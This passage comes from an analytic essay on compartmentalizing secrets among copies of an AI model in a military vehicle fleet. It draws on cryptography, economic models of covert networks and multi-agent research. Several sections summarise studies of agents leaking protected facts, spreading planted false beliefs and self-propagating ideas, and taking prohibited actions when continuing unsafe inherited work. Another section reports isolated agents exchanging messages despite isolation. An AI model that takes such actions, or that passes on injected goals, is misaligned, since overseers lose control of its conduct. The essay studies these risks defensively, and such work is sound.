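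*MNC* (2026) describes a broker of this kind for office work. Several agents know why their users are unavailable, but the coordinator needs only one time when everyone can meet. Messages pass through a reference monitor, a program that enforces rules on what an agent may disclose and what the receiver may later do with it. A disclosure is sufficient if it lets the receiver complete its declared operation, and anything that lets the receiver infer more is excess. The application sets the rules, so an agent requesting information cannot grant itself permission.

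*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a stricter variant in which agents handle only placeholders. A copy might write "send fuel to LOCATION-7", and a trusted program would check that the copy is allowed to use that value before filling in the coordinates. Nobody can read the coordinates from the copy because it never holds them. The fuel truck still needs them, so placeholders reduce the number of machines worth capturing but don't eliminate them.

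The broker's computer is unlikely to be a bottleneck if its answers come from a list, since a thousand vehicles asking one question a minute make only about 17 requests a second. The radio links are a much tighter constraint. When the enemy jams them, the vehicle at the roadside gets no answer and must follow some default. A default of going ahead can make the fleet block its own convoy, while a default of waiting lets the enemy paralyse the vehicles without capturing any of them.

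The broker can reduce this problem by answering in advance. Each morning it could give every vehicle a list of the nearby roads that the vehicle may block that day. The vehicle could then keep working even if communications were jammed all day, but an enemy who read the list would notice which road was missing.

Like the planner, the broker is a valuable target. A guarded data centre protects it from seizure, but an enemy in control of one vehicle could still ask plausible questions about twenty roads in turn, and a single "not tonight" would give away the route. The broker can refuse questions about distant roads, or declare some empty roads off limits as well, but both measures hinder uncompromised vehicles.

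Deleting a released fact is hard because a vehicle may have recorded other information based on it. A vehicle told about the convoy may write in its notes that it should take a detour until the trucks have passed, and deleting the original message leaves that note in place. Restoring the vehicle's copy of the AI to a state saved before the release removes both, but also erases everything else the copy has learned since then.

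### Resetting copies to a saved state

Shulman proposed regular resets for treaty inspectors. In the proposal, two countries that distrust each other agree to restrict a dangerous technology, and each admits joint inspection teams made up of emulations from both sides. A country would ordinarily fear that the inspectors might learn something useful for an attack. These inspectors can send only short, public messages, which leave little room for codes, and their operators regularly reset them to saved states. They can report a violation but cannot take any other information home.

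Resetting a copy to a saved state preserves everything in that state, including the copy's skills and standing orders, and limits what a captor can read to what the copy has learned since the last reset. For example, a vehicle that resets every midnight never holds more than a day of observations.

An inspector would lose little at each reset because its useful output fits into one short message, but a search vehicle would lose its local experience. It could send its notes to headquarters before the reset and receive the relevant ones in its next briefing. Somebody would have to judge which notes were relevant, and could easily leave out a remark about a bridge in a report about depots. A vehicle out of contact could encrypt its notes so that only headquarters can read them, which would keep them from a captor but also from the vehicle itself. Resets therefore seem well suited to guards,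 inspectors and short-lived advisers (such as the copies in Hanson's "safe"), and poorly suited to scouts.

### Limiting what a copy may do

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task requires. It limits what a copy can do as well as what it knows, so it helps even when an enemy controls the copy and withholding facts does little. A search vehicle, whoever is running it, might be able to report a depot and request fuel but not redirect a convoy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends small sets of tools and permissions for this reason. It also recommends separate identities for otherwise identical instances, so that investigators can trace an action to the instance that took it.

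*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a design that applies a similar rule to the movement of data. Instead of processing sensitive data itself, a planning agent writes a short program to do so. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks data from going to unauthorised destinations. If a forged report contained a hidden instruction to send all positions to an unknown address, the interpreter should stop the transfer even if the report had fooled every copy of the model.

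Limits on one copy do not stop it from persuading another. Computer scientists call a copy that is tricked into misusing its authority a confused deputy. An enemy controlling a captured search vehicle could report that a bridge has collapsed and ask the planner to reroute the convoy. The planner has the authority to do so, and the request comes from a copy of itself with valid keys. Unless the planner checks the claim independently, the limits on the vehicle will not prevent the diversion.

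Strict permissions also prevent useful initiative. A vehicle that detects the convoy heading for a damaged bridge may not be permitted to stop it. The fleet could allow any vehicle to halt a convoy but not to redirect one. An enemy who captured a vehicle could still delay the convoy, but not steer it into an ambush.

### Splitting a secret among five copies

Any copy might later need a fact that none needs now, such as where to gather if headquarters is destroyed. A broker can't be relied on to supply it, because the broker may be gone too. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method, now known as threshold secret sharing, that lets a group hold a secret that no single member knows.

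Suppose there are thirteen possible meeting points, numbered 0 to 12, and the right one is number 4. The commander wants any three of five copies to be able to recover this number, and any two to learn nothing. She picks two random numbers from 0 to 12, in this case 6 and 2. For copy number x she computes

4 + 6x + 2x²

and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 13.

| Copy | Result of the formula | Share (remainder) |
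|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 11 |
| 3 | 40 | 1 |
| 4 | 60 | 8 |
| 5 | 84 | 6 |

She gives each copy its share and deletes the rest. The formula describes a parabola, and the secret is its value at x = 0. Three points determine a parabola, so copies 1, 2 and 3 can work back to the secret:

3 × 12 − 3 × 11 + 1 × 1 = 4

The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 depend only on which copies take part, and they are not secret. For copies 2, 3 and 4, the multipliers are 6, −8 and 3. The sum is then 66 − 8 + 24 = 82, and the remainder is again 4.

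If the enemy reads copies 1 and 2, it learns the shares 12 and 11. For each of the thirteen meeting points, exactly one pair of random numbers would have produced those two shares, so the enemy knows no more about the meeting point than it did before, and more computing power would not help. Real systems use enormous numbers instead of 13, and usually split the key to an encrypted document instead of the document itself.

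Splitting the secret into shares can greatly reduce the risk. If the enemy has an independent 5% chance of reading each of the five copies, and every copy knows the meeting point, the enemy has about a 23% chance of learning it. If the copies hold shares instead, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

Sharing the secret this way makes it harder to recover when communication fails. A copy that needs the secret has one share and must reach two of the other four copies. If it has a 90% chance of reaching each one, it succeeds 99.6% of the time. That falls to 69% if the chance is 50%, and to 18% if it is 20%. These figures are too high because they treat the links as independent, while a jammer tends to cut all the links in an area together. Requiring two shares instead of three would raise the 18% to 59%, but it would also raise the enemy's chance of learning the secret from 0.1% to about 2.3%.

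The scheme also protects much better against an enemy who can only read a copy than against one who controls it. If the enemy runs copy 3 and reports its share as 2 instead of 1, the sum comes to 5, and the others set off for the wrong meeting point with no sign of an error. A fourth share would expose the mismatch but would require another link. The enemy could also use copy 3 to ask its partners for their shares. The partners need a rule about when to release them, such as after 48 hours without a signal from headquarters, but an enemy with a jammer might be able to block the signal for that long.

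### Facts that no one thinks to ask for

A broker cannot help a copy that doesn't know there is anything to ask. AI agents seem to be bad at asking even when they know whom to ask. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 160 workplace scenarios in which three to five agents each held part of the information. Every agent had an objective and a directory of which role knew about which subject, but had to work out for itself which facts it was missing. In 79.8% of the failures to request a needed fact, the agent never asked. In 10.3% it asked the wrong agent, and in the rest it used the wrong channel.

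A standard form can help compartmentalized instances coordinate. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a chatbot passes on a travel request in ordinary prose, and a booking agent assumes the wrong departure airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, the booking agent sees that the airport field is empty and asks before booking. Similarly, before blocking a road, a vehicle might have to fill in "friendly traffic expected tonight" and "condition of nearby bridges". It would learn from the fields what to ask about, without being given the answers. The form's designer must still foresee that bridges can matter, but that is much easier than foreseeing which bridge will matter and when.

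### Whether AI agents keep a compartment

Most of these tools use software to keep secrets from copies that should not have them. But a planner or cell leader may itself be a copy of the model, and it has to keep secrets while exchanging messages with copies that don't have them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* claims that agents routinely disclose what they were told to withhold, and cites two studies that support this to different degrees.

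Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, gave five agents private calendars and asked them to arrange a series of meetings. The agents could discuss when they were free, but their instructions restricted what they could reveal about conflicting appointments. An audit covered 36,858 messages from 504 games, and some of the games included an agent told to probe for secrets. Agents passed on a third agent's availability in 6,971 of these messages (19%) and a third agent's costs or errands in 1,757. They revealed what a private appointment was, such as a medical visit, in only 35 messages, about one in a thousand. In the main set of tasks, they never did so. The counts come from keyword searches and are approximate.

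The agents mostly protected what looked like a secret and passed on what looked like helpful logistics. That is tolerable in an office, but in a war logistics often need to be kept secret too. An enemy could use the information that another unit cannot reach the valley before dawn.

The secrets in YS and colleagues' scenarios are more obvious. In one, an agent for the personnel department must help plan layoffs without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave. With a plain prompt, the rate of critical privacy violations ranged from 1.5% for DeepSeek-R1 to 24.3% for Llama 4 Maverick, and 30.9% of scenarios contained at least one violation. "Routinely" is therefore fair only for some models.

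Better instructions helped a lot. In one variant, an extra call to the same model before each turn analysed the other agents' knowledge and goals. GPT-4o's violation rate fell from 9.2% to 1.9%, while its score for sharing permitted facts with the right recipients rose from 0.44 to 0.52. Llama 4 Maverick also improved on both measures. Because secrecy and sharing improved together, the result gives some support to the view that a fleet can have both secrecy and coordination.

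*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tested seven fairly small open models in 4,410 combinations of two agents and a task. Models that shared more of the necessary facts also leaked more of the inappropriate ones. The most forthcoming model shared about 46% of what the task required and fully revealed about 5% of what it should have withheld, while Llama 3.1 8B shared about 25% and revealed less than 1%. Leakage rose up to threefold when conversations lengthened from one turn to six. These results are compatible with those of YS and colleagues, because better instructions could still improve a single model on both counts, despite the trade-off across models.

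Agents do worst when the secret bears directly on the task. In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) staged 200 negotiations among three to seven agents, and told each agent exactly which facts to protect and the penalty for disclosing them. GPT-5 still leaked 25.0% of its private information, Claude Opus 4.1 leaked 31.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 50.7%. Most leaks were hints, and agents fully disclosed only 5% to 10% of the private information. But a hint, such as an order to clear one particular road by midnight, can be enough for an enemy. In an earlier dataset paper, also called *MAGPIE* (2025), agents were simply asked for a fact they had orders to protect. GPT-4o gave it away in 5.7% of cases, and Llama-70B in 82.5%.

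Unlike copies in a fleet, the negotiators had conflicting interests. This difference could make leaks either less or more likely in a fleet, since a copy has no need to reveal a secret to win a bargain but also has less reason to be guarded with a loyal partner who asks for help. Newer models may well do better than those in these experiments. Still, a planner sends many messages. At one slip per thousand, the rate for appointment descriptions in the audit by Zou and colleagues, it would have a better than even chance of giving something away over a thousand messages.

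A fleet could avoid relying on discretion by restricting its copies to fixed message formats that have no room for secrets. Zou and colleagues also tested scheduling programs that work this way, without language models. When every participant sent the organiser its full list of costs, the program scheduled all the meetings. A program that allowed only yes-or-no replies to one proposed time after another scheduled about 63%. The most private program offered at most two times at once and scheduled 46% to 49%, though part of that shortfall arose because it was designed to give up early. Language models talking freely scheduled 77% to 93%. Another program disclosed about twice as much as the one that sent full cost lists and did no better. More disclosure helped only up to a point, as this view predicts, but the programs that disclosed very little performed much worse.

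The results also depended on which facts the agents withheld. When appointments differed in how costly they were to move, GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick both scheduled about 77% of their meetings. Llama revealed less of its calendar, yet its avoidable costs were less than a sixth of GPT-5.4 Mini's. GPT-5.4 Mini reported when it was free as readily as other models did, but it mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of the messages checked, against 29.2% for the others. Its partners therefore could not tell which appointments were costly to move. Similarly, a planner might safely hide the convoy from its cells, but the cells would need a way to tell it that leaving the road tonight means losing a depot.

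## How much damage a compartment can prevent

Hiding the convoy caused the planner a lot of trouble, and whether it was worthwhile depends on how much the fleet would otherwise have lost. Economists have studied the same trade-off in criminal and terrorist organizations, where one arrest can lead the police to other members. Their way of counting losses applies fairly well to a fleet of AI instances, but their account of what members gain by knowing about each other mostly doesn't.

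### Pairs and hubs

*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) starts with an organization of four people, A, B, C and D. A member links himself to another by disclosing something that would let the police find him, such as his real name or address. The disclosure makes him more cooperative, which raises the organization's payoff by 1. Telling a second person adds nothing. Each member the police catch reduces the payoff by 2, and when they catch someone, they also catch everyone whose details he holds.

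The police have a 1/4 chance of catching A directly, and the same chance of catching B. If A gives B his details, the link does harm only when the police catch B and would have missed A. The chance of this is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. Losing A is a loss of 2, so the average loss from the link is 3/8, well below its benefit of 1. B should give his details to A for the same reason.

C and D are at least as exposed, and the police catch each of them directly with probability b. Suppose C gives his details to A. The police can now reach C by catching A, or by catching B, who leads them to A. They catch at least one of the two with probability 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16. This matters only if they would otherwise have missed C, so the link costs

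2 × 7/16 × (1 − b) = 7/8 × (1 − b)

C could instead give his details to D, for a loss of 2b(1 − b). Both expressions contain the factor 1 − b, so linking C to D is better when 2b is less than 7/8. C and D should therefore form their own pair if b is below 7/16, or about 44%, and both link to A and B, who become the organization's hub, if b is above it. At b = 0.3, for example, the loss is 0.42 from linking C to D and about 0.61 from linking him to the hub. At b = 0.6, the losses are 0.48 and 0.35.

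The most exposed members should be the ones attached to the hub, because they should not hold anyone else's details and the police would probably have caught them anyway. The equivalent rule for a fleet is that a vehicle close to the enemy should store very little information about other vehicles, while headquarters can store everything about that vehicle.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac extend this to larger organizations. If everyone faces a similar risk, the best structure is either separate pairs or no links at all. If the risks differ enough, the one or two safest members become a hub for the most exposed ones, and those in between may still form pairs.

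They also consider police who look for criminal activity instead of watching particular people. An inactive member is then never caught, so he makes an excellent hub. In the four-person example, they value three active members attached to an inactive hub at 3, and two active pairs at 0.5. The comparison is a little unfair, because only the second figure subtracts the losses that members' own activity causes. Subtracting them from both gives 1.5 and 0.5, so the inactive hub is still worth more. A planner in a guarded data centre is this kind of hub, since it knows about every cell and never goes near the road.

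### What the links are for

In the full model, links are useful only because they give members power over one another. Each member repeatedly decides whether to do his share of the work. Doing it benefits everyone, but the effort outweighs what he gets back, so he would rather leave it to the others. Someone who holds his details can punish him for not doing his share. Baccara and Bar-Isaac mention a journalist covering organized crime who had to disclose his own address and those of close relatives.

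They note that the best outcome would be for everyone to cooperate and nobody to disclose anything. Selfish members may not do this without the threat of punishment, but copies that share an aim presumably would. Taken literally, the model implies that a loyal fleet should have no links and would lose nothing by being divided into compartments.

This result is too optimistic because the model leaves out coordination. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) point out in *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* that members can plan and act together under code names, as the Italian resistance did in the Second World War, without knowing who or where the others are. Code names can hide some facts in a fleet too. For example, a vehicle can ask "cell 14" for fuel without knowing where cell 14 is based. But a code name can't keep vehicles off the northern road if they don't know that something important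 is coming along it. Fleet designers can use the model's way of counting losses, but they have to work out the value of sharing each fact themselves.

The 2008 paper adds the chance that a prisoner reveals what he knows, written γ. If the police catch each member directly with probability α, and each lost member costs k, a link within a pair costs

k × γ × α × (1 − α)

Suppose that α is 1/4, losing a member does 8 units of damage and a link brings 1 unit of benefit. The link's expected damage is then 1.5γ, so it is worth having as long as prisoners reveal what they know less than two thirds of the time. If an enemy can read a copy's whole memory, γ is 1 and the link does more harm than good. A fleet should therefore sometimes keep secrets that a human organization with the same risks and stakes could share. Hardware that erases its memory before the enemy can read it would lower γ again.

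When members face different risks, the organization first responds to a rising γ by moving members from the hub into separate pairs, which doesn't change the number of members with links. Only at higher values of γ does it start cutting links, and eventually it has none. Baccara and Bar-Isaac conclude that harsher interrogation can make a terrorist group more decentralized without making it less effective.

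A high γ also makes long chains more dangerous. If each prisoner gives up the next person with probability 1/2, the police reach the end of a five-link chain about 3% of the time. If the prisoners are copies that the police can read in full, they always reach the end unless someone has broken the chain, so cut-outs are more valuable to a fleet than to a human network.

Other models treat links as channels for messages, which is closer to what a fleet needs. In *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (2008), Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers look for the best compromise between secrecy and communication. If all members are equally exposed, the best network is either a star, with one person at the centre, or one in which everyone talks to everyone, depending on how easily the enemy detects communication. Cell-like structures are best only if a member's exposure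 depends on his position in the network. That assumption probably suits a fleet, because a copy that handles more messages is easier to locate by radio.

Nagaraja and Anderson, in *The topology of covert conflict*, simulated a network of 400 members in which an attacker removes some members every round and the network recruits replacements. When the attacker removed the members with the most links, a network that did not reorganize lost more than half of its largest connected part within three rounds. When well-connected members split themselves into cells, the network stayed connected throughout. The attacker then did better by removing the members on the most routes between others. Combining cells with delegation, in which prominent members hand their role to others, protected better against this. In a fleet with cells, the relays and cut-outs lie on most of the routes, so an enemy trying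 to break up the fleet would do well to look for them first.

### What compartments cannot hide

All of these models assume that a captor cannot get information from a member who was never told it. This is only partly true of copies, because compartments do not protect the weights that all the copies share.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a fleet of 1,000 instances is divided into 100 equal compartments, each holding 1% of the context valuable to an enemy. In an open fleet, an enemy who captures one instance gets everything. If nothing valuable is in the weights, an enemy who captures one instance of the compartmentalized fleet gets only 1%, so compartments prevent 99% of the loss. But if half of the value is in the weights, the enemy gets all of that half and 1% of the other half, or 50.5% in total, so compartments prevent only 49.5% of the loss.

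| Share of the value that is in the weights | Loss from one capture, one model | Loss from one capture, ten models |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 9.1% |

Smaller compartments hardly reduce the loss when much of the value is in the weights. If half of the value is there, putting every copy in its own compartment would only reduce the loss from 50.5% to 50.05%. These figures assume that the compartments stay isolated, although AI agents sometimes reveal secrets by accident.

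The value of seized weights to an enemy depends partly on whether it already has them. If the fleet runs a model that anyone can download, the weights in a seized copy reveal nothing new, but only because the enemy could study the model before the war began.

How much damage a compartment can prevent also depends on how the fleet learns. If a fleet trained its copies' experience into the weights every night, as Patel's imagined firm might, compartments could no longer protect the secrets in that experience. Notes seem safer for anything recent, because compartments can protect them.

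Finally, the damage a compartment can prevent depends on how much an enemy can do by practising on a captured copy. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models all fail on the same inputs. An enemy can search for such inputs on a captured copy, and no briefing policy would prevent that.

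### Different models for different compartments

A fleet could limit this loss by running several models. Suppose it runs ten models, each in its own ten compartments, and what an enemy learns from one model is useless against the others. One capture then exposes a tenth of the value in the weights, as the last column of the table shows. If half of the value is in the weights, the loss falls from 50.5% to 5.5%.

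This protection wears off fairly quickly. After ten random captures, the enemy would have seen into about ten of the hundred compartments, but it would hold the weights of between six and seven of the ten models on average. At one capture in a thousand vehicles per day, ten captures take about ten days. The assumption that the models have nothing in common is also optimistic. Many of the same decoys would probably fool ten versions of one base model, each with a little extra training.

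Using several models gives up some of the advantages of identical copies. Instances of different models are worse at predicting each other and can't simply exchange their internal states. The planner needs a duplicate of each model to rehearse its orders, and whoever tests for loyalty has to test ten models instead of one. Unless all ten models are equally good, some compartments have to use a worse one.

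These drawbacks are smaller if each compartment has its own model. Copies that work together closely can then still have the same weights, and misunderstandings occur mostly between copies that exchange few messages anyway. The planner is the exception because it has to deal with all ten models, but the opinions it gets are less likely to share mistakes.

### How the work divides

How much compartments hinder a fleet's work depends on how often copies in different compartments need each other. A fleet of 1,000 copies has 499,500 possible pairs. If the fleet is divided into 100 compartments of ten, each compartment contains 45 pairs, so 4,500 pairs, or less than 1% of the total, share a compartment. If all pairs are equally likely to need each other, about 99% of those that do are in different compartments.

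Enlarging the compartments is a poor remedy. With compartments of 100 instances, about 90% of the pairs still cross a boundary, while each capture exposes a tenth of the context instead of a hundredth.

Work is rarely spread this evenly, though. Vehicles searching one valley need data on which tracks their neighbours have already covered, but seldom need data from a valley 200 kilometres away. Suppose each vehicle makes ten requests a day to other vehicles, for a total of 10,000 across the fleet. If the requests go to vehicles at random, about 9,900 of them cross a boundary. If 95% go to the other nine vehicles in the same valley, only 500 cross one, and a broker or a planner could handle those with some care.

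The fleet's designers can choose boundaries to suit the work, but one set may not suit every task. Compartments drawn around valleys work well for finding depots but badly for a convoy that has to pass through five valleys in a night. The planner could set up a temporary compartment along the route, with one vehicle from each cell, but those vehicles would then hold information about both the convoy and their own cells, which makes them more valuable to capture. A temporary compartment also cannot cover needs that nobody foresaw, such as the need to pass on news of the damaged bridge.

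Some tasks need a minimum number of participants, however the fleet is divided. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) considers agents that are each right 65% of the time and settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. To be right 90% of the time, an agent has to hear from 16 others. In a compartment of ten, it can hear from only nine, and the majority would be right about 83% of the time.

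This calculation assumes that the agents make independent mistakes. Copies that look at the same photograph probably make the same mistakes, so hearing from more of them helps less, and separating them does less harm. If each copy has its own view of the object, their mistakes are more independent, and a boundary that stops them from sharing information does more harm.

### Keeping errors from spreading

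So far, the only benefit of compartments has been that an enemy reads less. They might also stop a false report or a harmful instruction in one copy from reaching the rest. Niu and colleagues treat this like the spread of a disease. An agent that believes an error exposes each of its k neighbours to it an average of τ times before someone corrects it, and each exposure convinces the neighbour with probability q. The agent therefore passes the error on to about

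q × τ × k

others. If the result is below 1, the error tends to die out, and if it is above 1, it can spread through the network.

Agents need enough links for an accurate vote, but too many links let an error multiply, so there may be no number that is both accurate and safe. In Niu and colleagues' example, τ is 0.12 and a 90% accurate vote requires at least 16 links per agent. If a third of exposures convince the neighbour, an agent can have up to 24 links before the error starts to multiply, so 16 to 24 links meet both requirements. If two thirds do, the limit is 12 links, and no network is both accurate and safe.

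The result depends on how agents send messages. If each agent has a fixed number of messages to divide among its neighbours, adding a neighbour leaves fewer messages for the others, and the number of links no longer appears in the formula. Compartments protect more against errors in a fleet that broadcasts everything than in one that already limits how many messages each agent sends.

Niu and colleagues also tested six copies of Grok 4.3. Each copy had private information about a made-up yes-or-no question and a figure for its reliability, and the researchers gave one copy the wrong answer. An average of 0.67 neighbours accepted the error directly from that copy when each copy had two links, 1.33 when each had four, and 1.67 when each had five. In every case, a third of the neighbours who heard the error accepted it, because the copies followed the stated reliability figures exactly. The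 experiment therefore confirms that more links mean more exposure, but it gives little evidence of how gullible copies are in practice.

Evidence from other teams supports this, though the effect is modest. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports on 500 questions that a team of agents had answered correctly. When one agent then had to give a wrong answer, the team's answer changed most often if every agent was connected to every other. The effect was up to 19% lower if the agents formed a chain.

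### False beliefs in a shared memory

Cutting links between copies prevents much less damage if the copies still share a memory. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 540 invented claims. Each trial had six agents, one of which was told to promote a claim. In every round, the agents exchanged messages with their neighbours, updated their private notes, and could search a small simulated web and add articles to it. The models accepted between 0% and 9% of the claims when questioned individually. After ten rounds together, the other five agents accepted between 34% and 96%, depending on the model and on who could talk to whom.

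Dividing the agents into two communities barely helped most of the models. Acceptance by Qwen3-8B rose from 84.4% with all agents connected to 85.1% with two communities, while acceptance by GPT-5.5 fell from 52.3% to 48.3%. Claude Opus 5 benefited most, with acceptance falling from 47.2% to 33.7%. The effect was probably weak because all six agents could search the same web. A fleet whose cells can't communicate with each other but share a store of notes would have the same weakness.

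In one respect, the test was harder on the agents than a war might be on vehicles. The claims were about things that do not exist, and no web page contradicted them, whereas a vehicle that receives a report of a collapsed bridge can sometimes check the bridge itself.

An enemy who controls several copies can do more damage than one who controls a single copy. *Colosseum* (2026) describes agents that repeated a false claim about a colleague, such as that he would be away all week. On most of the network shapes tested, belief in the claim typically rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it. The team's overall success at scheduling meetings suffered less. Compartments would help by limiting how many captured copies can reach the same agent.

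### Harmful goals and inherited work

A copy can pass on a goal as well as a false fact. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) built 20 simulated office and engineering tasks and counted how often agents took a prohibited action. On normal tasks, the four model set-ups in the main comparison did so 0% to 5% of the time. When an agent had to continue another agent's half-finished, unsafe work, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%. That rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone asked the agent to do the same harmful thing.

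The weights never changed, so the difference came entirely from the context. This counts against an advantage people claim for copies, the ability to hand over their complete working state. A compartment that lets through only a short request would give the receiving copy a better chance of noticing that something is wrong. However, Wu and colleagues tested only one handover and did not show that unsafe behaviour would keep spreading by itself.

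In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They planted one such idea in a member of a six-agent programming team and later checked what the others had written in their memory files. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to AI supremacy over humans. When the first agent could write to all the others, harmless ideas spread in every model tested and harmful ones in some. When it could write to only one agent, which was in contact with the rest, few of the others adopted the idea. A single go-between was therefore a fairly good filter, although the researchers had selected ideas that spread well in the fully connected team.

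They then tried long chains, in which agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings but kept their files. Ideas selected for this setting could survive ten steps. Agents that saved the idea in the instructions they load at every start passed it on 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere. Regular resets therefore protect a fleet only if they also restore the startup instructions.

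Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions is much easier than any of this, and it worked better. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' study, it made the agent almost completely immune. A general reminder to think independently and judge the evidence helped much less in Yu and colleagues' study, where it lowered acceptance of their false claims only from 84.4% to 79.7%. A message with instructions to pass it on looks suspicious to an agent that has been warned, but a false report about a bridge looks like any other report. Compartments may therefore be more useful against false facts than against harmful goals, as long as the facts can't spread between compartments through a shared memory.

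Susceptibility also varies a lot between models, which is a reason to use several. In the chain experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If neighbouring compartments run different models, an idea that takes over one compartment may not spread to the next. But a mixed fleet also lets an attacker start with whichever model is most susceptible.

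*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured spread through shared files in larger groups. Each agent infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. If a boundary removed half of the contacts and all contacts were equally risky, these figures would fall to about 0.65 and 1.05. The milder outbreak would die out after infecting an average of about three agents, including the first, but the worse one could still grow.

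But some contacts were much riskier than others. More than half of the infected agents infected no others, and the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the agent with the most other agents reading its files. A fleet might therefore gain more by checking what its planner and brokers send out than by adding another hundred boundaries between search vehicles.

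### Gaps in the boundary, and corrections

A boundary between copies may also fail to separate them in practice. Wu and colleagues examined public systems for testing AI agents and found that some runs that were supposed to be separate could exchange data over a shared network or workspace, while other systems blocked this by default. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated came to share messages, and that a mistaken belief about how their work was scored guided much of what they did together.

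Once a false belief has spread, removing its source does very little. Halfway through some trials, Yu and colleagues silenced the agent that was promoting the claim. Five rounds later, the share of the other agents who accepted it had changed by less than one percentage point, because the articles and those agents' own notes were still there. A fleet that finds and shuts out a captured vehicle therefore still has to repair the damage it left behind.

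Corrections worked better. Adding articles that refuted the claim reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 57.1%, and sending a correction directly to every agent worked best, reducing it to 27.8%. Compartments hinder messages meant for every agent, but a fleet could keep one channel that reaches all its copies and use it only for signed corrections from headquarters. An enemy with a captured vehicle would also receive these corrections, and would learn from one about a bridge on the northern road that headquarters cares about that road.

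## Whether friction remains when every member wants the same thing

Taken literally, Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model implies that a loyal fleet would lose nothing by being divided into compartments. But in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*, the political scientist Shapiro (2008) considers what members need to know to do the right thing. What people want to do depends not only on their ultimate aims but also on their information and what they think it implies, so two people with exactly the same aims can want to do different things. Shapiro concludes that a covert organization may have to trade security against control even if its leaders and members agree completely about aims.

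### Headquarters and a field unit

His model is simple if everyone has the same aims. Suppose a headquarters and a field unit both want the unit to set up at the best point along a 20-kilometre road. Headquarters knows where that point is. The unit knows only that every point is equally likely to be the best, so if it hears nothing it goes to the middle, at kilometre 10.

Headquarters could tell the unit exactly where to go by sending a message, but the enemy might intercept it. The operation succeeds with probability l if headquarters stays silent, and with a lower probability h if it sends a message. Failure means a loss of f. If the operation succeeds but the unit is in the wrong place, the loss is B per kilometre of error.

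A message removes the error, so the expected cost of sending one is just the cost of possible failure:

(1 − h) × f

If headquarters stays silent and the best point is x kilometres from the middle, the expected cost is

(1 − l) × f + l × B × x

Headquarters should speak when silence would cost more, which is when

x > (l − h) × f / (B × l)

As a made-up example, let l be 0.9, h be 0.6, f be 10 and B be 1. The threshold on the right-hand side is then 3 / 0.9, or about 3.33 kilometres. Headquarters stays silent if the best point is between kilometres 6.67 and 13.33, which happens a third of the time, and the unit then misses by 1.67 kilometres on average. If safer radios raise h to 0.75, the threshold halves. Headquarters is then silent a sixth of the time, and the average miss during silence falls to 0.83 kilometres.

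| Policy | Average cost, h = 0.6 | Average cost, h = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Never send a message | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Always send a message | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Send one only above the threshold | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| The unit knows the best point from the start | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Even with identical aims and the best possible rule for when to speak, the operation costs 3.5 instead of 1. Only 0.5 of the extra 2.5 comes from the unit being in the wrong place. The other 2 comes from operations that fail because headquarters had to send a message. Counting only the fleet's visible mix-ups would therefore miss most of the friction.

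The threshold depends on the ratio of h to l. If the enemy gets better at finding silent units, so that l falls from 0.9 to 0.7 while h stays at 0.6, the threshold drops to about 1.4 kilometres and headquarters talks more. Shapiro also finds in his full model that government pressure can sometimes increase communication inside the group the government is hunting.

Loyal copies can also learn something from silence. The unit can work out headquarters' rule, so if it hears nothing, it can infer that the best point is between kilometres 6.67 and 13.33. Shapiro (2013), in *Models of Terrorist Organization*, describes a similar pattern as management by exception, in which the boss communicates only in particular situations. But the inference depends on a reliable link. If the enemy can block messages, headquarters may have tried to send the unit to kilometre 20 without getting through.

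The model leaves out two things that matter for a fleet. In the model, all the useful facts start at headquarters, so it can't represent a vehicle that has seen a damaged bridge. It also leaves out what an enemy would gain by reading a unit that knew the best point from the start, which is the reason for not telling the unit.

### What shared aims remove

In Shapiro's full model, the leader and the operative want different things, which adds a good deal of friction. Suppose the unit would like to be d kilometres below the point headquarters thinks best. If headquarters reports that point honestly, the unit subtracts d. Headquarters then has a reason to add d to its reports, the unit comes to expect that, and it can no longer learn the best point from exact messages. Vague messages such as "low" and "high" can still work, because headquarters wants to shift the unit only slightly, and switching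 from "low" to "high" would shift it too far.

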